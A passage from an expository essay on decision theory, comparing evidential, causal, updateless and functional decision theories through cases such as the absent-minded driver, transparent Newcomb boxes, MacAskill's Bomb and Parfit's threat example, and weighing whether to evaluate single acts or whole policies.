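| Tails | up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone signals "up". If a chooser signals "down" after tails, the demon almost certainly expected this, so it guesses correctly and the chooser gets 44. A chooser who always signals "up" gives the demon no information, so the demon guesses at random and the chooser averages 34 after tails. EDT therefore recommends "down", but a version of CDT that Gallow has defended recommends "up".

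Averaged over heads and tails, the evidential agent gets 42 and the follower of Gallow's theory gets 127. The evidential agent signals differently after heads and tails, so the demon can recognise heads, and the agent gets 40 when it might have got 400.

Evidential theorists can point out that EDT earns more after tails, 44 against 34, which is the only result after which the two theories recommend different signals. EDT's losses come after heads, when everyone does the same thing. If the 400 in the table were less than 60, EDT would also have the higher overall average, although that number is irrelevant to what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't consistently rely on arguments from riches, because those arguments favour different theories in different cases. He doesn't think his example refutes EDT.

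### A weaker standard

Weatherson remarks that a theory's success in one problem means little if a rival does better in another. This suggests a weaker standard than doing best in every problem. A theory would only have to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every problem and better in at least one.

The weaker standard is too demanding for a class of fair problems that includes DP(T) for every theory T. XDT+ does exactly what XDT does, and so gets the same payoffs, in every problem except DP(XDT). In that problem, XDT+ does better or, if XDT permits either box, removes the risk of taking the empty one. XDT therefore fails the weaker standard. XDT+ fails it because of XDT++, and the same argument applies to every theory.

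The computer scientists Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that every policy, even one that always turns down free money, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. An environment here is a program that receives an agent's acts and returns observations and rewards. A policy assigns an act to each history of what the agent has done and observed.

A simplified argument shows why. Suppose policy Q does better than policy P in some environment. Then at some point the two policies must choose different acts after the same observations and acts. We can write a program that produces those observations, then gives a large reward to any agent that does what P does next and nothing to any other agent. The program needs only a finite list of observations and acts, so it is computable. P does better than Q in this environment, so Q doesn't do at least as well as P in every environment.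 Restricting the class of environments to fair problems wouldn't help, because this environment rewards agents only for what they do.

The two results are compatible because only one of them assumes that the description of a problem is true. XDT+ takes the better box in DP(XDT) because it can rely on a true description of how the boxes were filled. Some computable environments contain the same two boxes and the same announcement, but the announcement is false and the other box is better, so XDT+ does worse than XDT there. The weaker standard therefore excludes every theory if descriptions are always true, but excludes no policy if any description might be false. To rank policies in the second case, someone has to weight the environments, for example by probability, and with suitable weights almost any policy could rank first.

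## Choosing an act for this situation or a policy for all of them

Leike and Hutter's policies depend only on what an agent has done and observed, and no procedure can distinguish situations more finely than that. If two situations look exactly alike to an agent, it has to treat them alike, even if different acts would be best in them. The table of best acts has a separate row for each situation, but an agent can't tell which row applies without knowing which situation it is in.

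A decision theory could therefore compare the acts available in the present situation, given everything the agent knows about it, or compare policies by how well they do across all the situations in which the agent might have found itself. These comparisons usually lead to the same choice, but sometimes the best policy prescribes an act that looks terrible once the agent knows which situation it is in.

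### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced the problem of a driver whose road passes two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

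Following the rule "Turn at the second exit" would get him 4. The rule contains no names, so it is universal in Hare's sense, and it is short, so it is fairly general too. But he can't follow it, because he can't tell from anything he sees or remembers which exit is the second. If he doesn't randomise, he can only leave at every exit, which gets him 0, or at none, which gets him 1.

He does better by leaving some of the time. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

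(1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*².

As in Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, the expected payoff peaks where its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero, which gives *p* = 2/3 and an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a coin normally gains nothing for someone who maximises expected utility, since the coin only mixes acts he could have chosen directly. It helps the driver because it sometimes makes him act differently at two places he can't tell apart.

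Piccione and Rubinstein use the driver to raise a puzzle. Suppose he doesn't randomise and plans to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that his plan takes him past both, so this is equally likely to be either. Leaving now would be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while his plan is worth only 1. So he wants to abandon the plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences haven't changed. But he can't settle on leaving either. If his plan were to leave, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first, and he ought to drive on.

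Randomising doesn't remove the puzzle. With *p* = 2/3, in 300 trips he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second 200 times, so on arriving at an exit he should think it is the first with probability 3/5. If he now replaces 2/3 with a new probability *r*, for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4*r* − 3*r*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*r*),

which peaks at *r* = 1/3. He again wants to change the plan that was best when he set out.

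Aumann, Hart and Perry answer in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. At an exit, the driver controls only what he does there. He should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed, so he still expects to drive on there with probability 2/3. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he drives on and this is the first exit, he will reach the second, where he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If this is the second, driving on pays 1. So driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5. Neither act is better, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. The calculation that led to 1/3 was wrong because it used a new plan but kept the 3/5, which is correct only if he follows the old one.

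The probability of 3/5 is strange in itself, because the driver began his journey certain that the first exit was still ahead, and nothing has surprised him since. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept that an absent-minded person's probabilities may change without new information.

Their answer shows that a driver who checks the best plan one exit at a time will find no reason to change it. But a bad plan can pass this check too. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. A driver who plans to leave at every exit knows that this one is the first. If he drove on, he would leave at the second and get nothing, so he leaves now and gets 1, even though he would have got 2 by driving past both. He can discover this only by considering a change at both exits at once. Aumann and his co-authors assume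 that the driver has already made a plan before he sets out, so the example isn't an objection to them, but it does show that the planning is essential.

Comparing whole plans also makes the 3/5 unnecessary, because the formula 4*p* − 3*p*² evaluates the trip from the start and contains no probability of being at one exit or the other. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* presents Dai's theory as a generalisation of this method. Under the theory, an agent does not update on its present situation and chooses the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility.

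### Two copies and one policy

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory (UDT) didn't quite compare whole plans. It took whatever the agent observed and looked for the best response to that one observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as

EU(Y, in response to X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

X is the observation, Y is a possible response, and each E is a full course of events. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's algorithm responded to X with Y, and U(E) is how much the agent values E. The formula includes courses of events in which the agent observes something other than X, because how it would respond to X may affect those too, for instance through a predictor.

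Dai then found a simple case in which this fails. Someone has just copied you and told one copy "1" and the other "2". You hear "1". Each copy picks A or B without talking to the other. If the two copies pick differently, each gets $10. Otherwise, both get nothing.

To evaluate picking A when you hear "1", you have to know what that choice implies about what the same algorithm picks when it hears "2". If it implies that the other copy also picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that the other copy picks B, so you expect nothing either way. If it implies that the other copy picks B, then A and B are both worth $10, so you break the tie, perhaps alphabetically, and pick A. The other copy reasons and breaks the tie in the same way, so it also picks A and you both get nothing.

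Dai's correction, UDT1.1, evaluates a complete policy *f*, which assigns a response to every possible observation:

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the best policy first, and only then looks up its response to what it has observed.

| Policy | Told "1" | Told "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

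The last two policies are still tied, but the copies can now break the tie in the same way without harm. If both settle on the third policy, one picks A and the other picks B. Their identical reasoning no longer leads to identical acts, because it now leads them to the same policy, which prescribes different acts for the different numbers they hear.

Without the numbers, the copies would be like the driver. Each policy would have only one entry, and the best they could do is toss separate coins and win half the time, for an average of $5 each. The number is therefore worth $5 to each of them, although hearing "1" is a reason to prefer A to B only because of the other entry in the policy. This complicates the complaint that Abby's alphabetical rule relied on an irrelevant number of options, since a fact that has no bearing on which act is better can still belong in a rule. Abby's rule is still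 a bad one, because nobody coordinates with her based on how many options she has.

Dai claims success only for agents who share both an algorithm and preferences. Copies that wanted different things might disagree about which policy was best, and the correction doesn't resolve that disagreement.

### What functional decision theory holds fixed

*Functional Decision Theory* gives formulas for causal decision theory and its rival, FDT, side by side:

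CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for what the agent has observed, and V for utility. "Argmax over a" means the act a that maximizes the expression after it.

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It varies the output of the agent's decision function, much as TDT does, rather than the physical act. It also uses x only to identify which output the agent is choosing, whereas a CDT agent updates its probabilities on x. On seeing a full box, an FDT agent considers "my output on seeing a full box" and uses the probabilities it had before looking to work out what would follow from each possible value of that output, including the chance that it would have found the box empty.

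Read literally, the formula changes only the function's output for these probabilities, this graph and this observation. The function's outputs for other inputs stay the same unless the graph has an arrow to them. FDT then has the same trouble with the two copies as Dai's first theory, since the agent has to know whether changing its output on hearing "1" also changes its output on hearing "2". Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version in which agents choose policies. They leave it out because it makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents, none of which appear in their paper.

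On Schwarz's broader reading in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an agent who considers two-boxing has to suppose that FDT *in general* recommends it, so that every FDT agent in history who faced the problem would take both boxes. He then considers a case where FDT in fact recommends one act in problem P and another in problem P′. When an agent in P supposes that FDT recommends something else there, may the agent hold fixed what FDT recommends in P′? If not, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different kind of problem.

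This would be a serious defect in a general theory. Imagine that the walker with the umbrella follows FDT and will meet Newcomb's predictor next week. If supposing that FDT outputs "leave the umbrella" also changed its output for the boxes, a million dollars could depend on whether she took an umbrella, and the chance of rain would hardly matter.

The best reply is that the formula doesn't require this. It specifies the output for a particular input, and we can change one value of a function while leaving the others the same. The umbrella and the boxes are different inputs, so the walker may hold her answer about the boxes fixed when she considers the umbrella.

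Schwarz can answer that FDT is a rule that calculates its outputs, not a table of them. A rule that gave a different answer about the umbrella would be a different rule, and it might also treat the boxes differently. Mathematics doesn't determine which of its other answers would stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this. Their formula takes the graph as given, and they call working out its structure perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. But choosing whole policies removes the difficulty *within* a problem. An agent that compares the four policies for the two copies never has to guess what one response implies about another, because each policy specifies both.

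Another of Schwarz's cases shows that the difficulty remains for other people who follow the same theory. A man wonders whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he greatly prefers a miserable existence to none. So FDT recommends that he have children.

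To see how strong the resemblance must be, suppose he values a miserable life at 10, a happy one at 100 and never existing at 0. Let *r* be the probability that his father's choice came from the same output as his own, and suppose that if it did not, his father would still have had him. Having children is then worth 10 and not having them is worth (1 − *r*) × 100, so FDT recommends having children only if *r* is above 0.9. A defender can add that, under the formula, the two choices are one output only if father and son had the same probabilities, graph and observations, which real fathers and sons never do.

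But Schwarz stipulates that the choices were the same, so this doesn't answer his case. FDT's advice there seems wrong because the man is making himself miserable to secure his existence, which he already has.

*What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, by Barnett, proposes a policy-based version of causal decision theory (CDT), so FDT isn't the only way to choose policies. Barnett thinks CDT is right about what depends on what but neglects predictors and simulations, which respond to how the agent would act. Barnett's theory also doesn't condition on some of the agent's observations, which Barnett defends as an advantage for an agent that needs to give others reliable assurances. Whether to evaluate acts or policies is therefore a separate issue from the dispute between causal, evidential and functional theories, and so is the puzzle about the man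 who already exists.

### Transparent boxes and a visible bomb

The same puzzle arises in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Suppose she is right 99% of the time. A policy then needs two entries, one for seeing the second box full and one for seeing it empty.

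| If the second box is full | If the second box is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| leave the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $990,010 |
| leave the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $990,000 |
| take the $1,000 | take the $1,000 | $11,000 |
| take the $1,000 | leave the $1,000 | $10,010 |

The first policy is best, and FDT agents follow it. CDT and EDT both recommend the third, as they did in Gibbard and Harper's variant, because the agent can already see what is in the boxes.

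Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives EDT agents a reason to avoid information. Suppose an EDT agent can put on a blindfold beforehand, and the predictor bases her forecast on what the blindfolded agent will do. This is the ordinary problem with an opaque box. The agent takes one box and averages $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An agent that chooses by policy gains nothing from the blindfold, because it could adopt a policy that ignores what it sees.

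An agent that leaves $1,000 behind but keeps a million loses relatively little. The loss looks worse after a small change to the predictor's rule. Suppose she fills the second box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing that box *empty*. The best policy is now to leave the $1,000 if the second box is empty and take everything if it is full. Of every 100 agents with this policy, 99 get $1,001,000. The other one sees an empty box, leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing.

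The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a more extreme case, known as Bomb. In one version, the agent has to take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. Left is either empty or contains a real bomb, which will burn the agent slowly to death if it takes Left. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if he expected the agent to take Right on seeing it there, and otherwise put nothing in it. His error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. It sees the bomb in Left.

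CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left. To see why, let *c* be the disutility of cleaning and *D* the disutility of burning to death. An agent whose policy is to take Right on seeing a bomb will almost certainly see one and have to clean, so its expected disutility is about *c*. An agent whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly find Left empty and avoid cleaning. It burns only if the predictor made a mistake, which has probability 10⁻²⁴, so its expected disutility is 10⁻²⁴ × *D*. Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning.

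Judging by the risks people take, hardly anyone thinks this death is so much worse than the cleaning that Left is the worse policy. Suppose an agent would pay $100 to avoid the cleaning and would run a one-in-100,000 risk of this death to save $100. Then D is 100,000 times *c*, and Left is the better policy by a factor of 10¹⁹. The same kind of calculation favours leaving the $1,000. But the agent in the story is about to burn, rather than running a tiny risk of it.

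Schwarz says much the same about a blackmail case. Paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, but under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. He replies that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table". He grants that selfish agents who follow FDT may do better on average across a population, because their reputation or predictability keeps them from facing bad choices. But he thinks it is better to test a theory across a wide range of decision problems, however these came about, and that agents who use what they can see usually win on that test. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

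Choosing a policy does better than choosing an act if we count every agent who might have been in the story, weighted by probability, but worse if we count only agents who have seen the bomb. The two sides disagree about whose winnings to count, so neither can settle the matter by comparing winnings.

Defenders of FDT also reply that if the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent, the simulation sees a bomb in Left too. An agent that sees a bomb therefore can't be sure the bomb is real. The agent may be the simulation, and if the simulation takes Left, the real agent finds that box empty. This makes Bomb resemble the driver's problem, because the agent can't tell whether it is being simulated or making the real choice, just as the driver can't tell which exit he is at. *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* treats all predictors this way, as further occasions on which the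 agent chooses with the same information, and notes that the driver's problem then has the same structure as a version of Parfit's hitchhiker.

This would make choosing Left much less strange, since the agent would no longer be acting against what it knows. But it works only for some predictors. A predictor who relied on a personality test wouldn't create anybody who sees a bomb, yet FDT would still give the same advice. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a broader form of the reply, in which someone who refuses to pay the blackmailer is probably only a hypothetical version of himself. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical. If the agent does know this, the reply doesn't help.

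It is also unclear whether anyone could have the beliefs that the story requires. Suppose our agent began with a 1-in-1,000 suspicion that the account of the predictor was false and that somebody had put a bomb in Left regardless. The policy of taking Left then has an expected loss of at least D/1,000, which is 100 times *c*, so Right is the better policy. An agent that chooses by policy would burn only if it started out with almost no doubt about the predictor. People who find Left absurd may be relying partly on doubts that the story excludes, but a general theory also has to cover an agent without those doubts.

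### Good dispositions and bad acts

Philosophers discussed this conflict before FDT existed. David Gauthier held that it is rational to act on dispositions it is rational to have. Derek Parfit denied this, and Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presents a variation on Parfit's main example.

Tom always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them. Not wanting to go through this again, Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and he makes sure everyone can see this too. The next day, Tom sees that threats are useless and leaves him alone. One day, Tom has a mental lapse and threatens Joe anyway. Joe ignores him, and the bomb goes off.

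Chappell concludes that Joe was right to acquire the disposition and wrong to act on it. By the same comparison as in Bomb, the pill is worth taking when ε × D is less than the burden of shining shoes every day, where ε is the chance of a lapse on any day and D is now the harm from the explosion. But once Tom has made the threat, Joe can save his life by shining shoes.

The example is better than some of Chappell's others because Tom cares only about what Joe will do. In one of the others, a demon tortures anyone whose reasoning reaches a minimum standard of rationality. Defenders of FDT can dismiss that case as unfair because the demon penalises a way of thinking, just as the offer to alphabetical choosers rewards one.

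Joe would gain nothing from a disposition to ignore threats except when Tom actually makes one, though someone who agrees with Gauthier might first suggest it as an improvement. Joe only has to respond to threats that Tom makes, so the exception would always apply, and Tom would see this and start making threats again. The patched rule for Newcomb's problem was too narrow, but this exception leaves no threats for Joe to ignore. Joe can only choose between giving in whenever Tom threatens him and refusing even when refusing will kill him.

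That gives Gauthier's side some support. If Joe accepts that he should be someone who refuses, and knew when he took the pill that this covered lapses, then he has already considered the present situation, and the only thing new to him is that it has happened. On Chappell's view, Joe did well to make himself do something irrational, but it seems inconsistent to approve of taking the pill while condemning what the pill is for.

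Parfit's side can accept this description, because taking the pill and refusing are different acts with different effects. Taking the pill prevents a great many threats, but refusing on the day of the lapse prevents none, since Tom has already made his threat and nobody will be around to make another. Similarly, a patient can be right to take a drug that causes dizziness even if the dizziness isn't good for her. And if the pill leaves Joe unable to give in, his refusal isn't a choice, so it can't be rational or irrational.

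Gauthier's principle is more demanding in that second case, because it requires Joe to refuse even if he could do otherwise. The best support for it comes from agents who can't take pills. They can have the benefits of a disposition only if they are willing to act on it when the time comes, and they would find that hard if they regarded the act as irrational. This is a strong argument that a rational agent would *want* to accept Gauthier's principle. But an agent can also accept a principle for its effects, as in Yudkowsky's threat about the alphabetical boxes, and that doesn't make the principle true.

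### Separate theories of acts, policies and agents

The two sides may not really disagree. Cole Wyeth recently distinguished *action theory*, *policy theory* and *agent theory*, and thinks they should be separate fields. Action theory is about which act to take, given what one now knows. Policy theory is about which policy to follow across the situations one might meet. Agent theory is about what sort of agent to be or to build, which also matters when others respond to features of an agent besides its choices.

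On this view, taking Right is the best act in Bomb and taking Left is the best policy, just as Joe's pill was a good choice and his refusal a bad one. CDT and UDT then answer different questions, so they aren't rivals. MacAskill has expressed a similar view. Some people who sympathise with FDT suggest a related compromise, on which FDT is a theory of commitment rather than a theory of rational choice. On that theory, one should commit as early as possible to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to, and the agent who takes Left is keeping that commitment.

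Defenders of updateless theories have two main objections to the division. The first is that a description of the agent's present beliefs and options isn't enough to define a decision problem, because we also need to know how an agent with a given procedure could come to be in that position. They would define a problem as a mechanism that takes any decision procedure and returns a result. The result may depend on what the procedure would output for several possible observations, as when the predictor works out what an agent would do on seeing a full box. They would then judge procedures by their average results.

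Under this definition, some familiar examples are flawed. If everyone in the chewing-gum case follows CDT, they all chew and the correlation with the gene disappears, much as the link between treatment and sickness did when all the patients followed EDT. The agent's beliefs would then be false of agents like itself, and we can hardly blame a theory for the choices of an agent we have misinformed. The transparent boxes don't have this flaw, since for any decision procedure we can find out what it does on seeing a full box and fill the box accordingly.

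However, this argument isn't enough to rule out separate theories of acts. An agent that sees the bomb has accurate information. It is in one of the rare situations that the mechanism could always produce, and it still has to choose. David Lewis wanted decision theory to advise even agents who are somewhat irrational about themselves. By that standard, it should also advise this agent, which need not be irrational about itself.

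The second objection is that an agent isn't a series of separate choosers. Many choices belong to *one* agent because they serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. A theory on which Joe should take the pill and then defeat its purpose gives poor advice to Joe as a whole. The case of the absent-minded driver supports this, since he does best by treating what he does at both exits as a single plan.

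But whether Joe's choices have a common purpose depends on what he cares about. If he wants to do well on average across all the ways things might have gone, refusing serves the same purpose as taking the pill. If he wants to do well in the world he actually lives in, he learns from Tom's lapse which world that is, and an explosion there doesn't help him. The driver has no such conflict, because both exits are on the same road and he wants the same thing from the whole trip.

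Wyeth's division clarifies what each theory is used to evaluate, but it doesn't resolve the conflict for an agent facing the bomb. The agent can take only one box, so it can't take Right as the best act and also take Left as part of the best policy. If it should follow action theory now, the best policy no longer bears on its choice. If it should follow policy theory now, action theory has nothing left to decide. The separation is therefore easiest to accept for someone designing an agent or planning in advance, and hardest for the agent itself.

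Unlike CDT and EDT, policy theories also need a *prior* to compare policies, meaning the probabilities the agent had, or ought to have had, before it observed anything. Suppose two agents see the bomb in Left. Both are now certain that it is there, and one cares about cleaning and about staying alive exactly as much as the other does. One began by trusting the story about the predictor completely, and the other with the 1-in-1,000 doubt. Under CDT, both should take Right, but under UDT the first should take Left and the second Right, although they agree about everything that either act would now bring about.

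By the usual definition, these two agents face the same decision problem. A defender of policies can reply that this definition is too narrow and that the description of a decision problem should include the agent's prior. The broader definition is as general as the original, since one rule still covers every agent. But it makes the right choice depend on what an agent once believed about possibilities it can now see are not actual, and it requires an account of which earlier beliefs count. An agent that has always known about the predictor has an obvious prior to use, but one that first hears of him while looking at the bomb has to work out what it would have believed before it had any evidence, including evidence that predictors exist.
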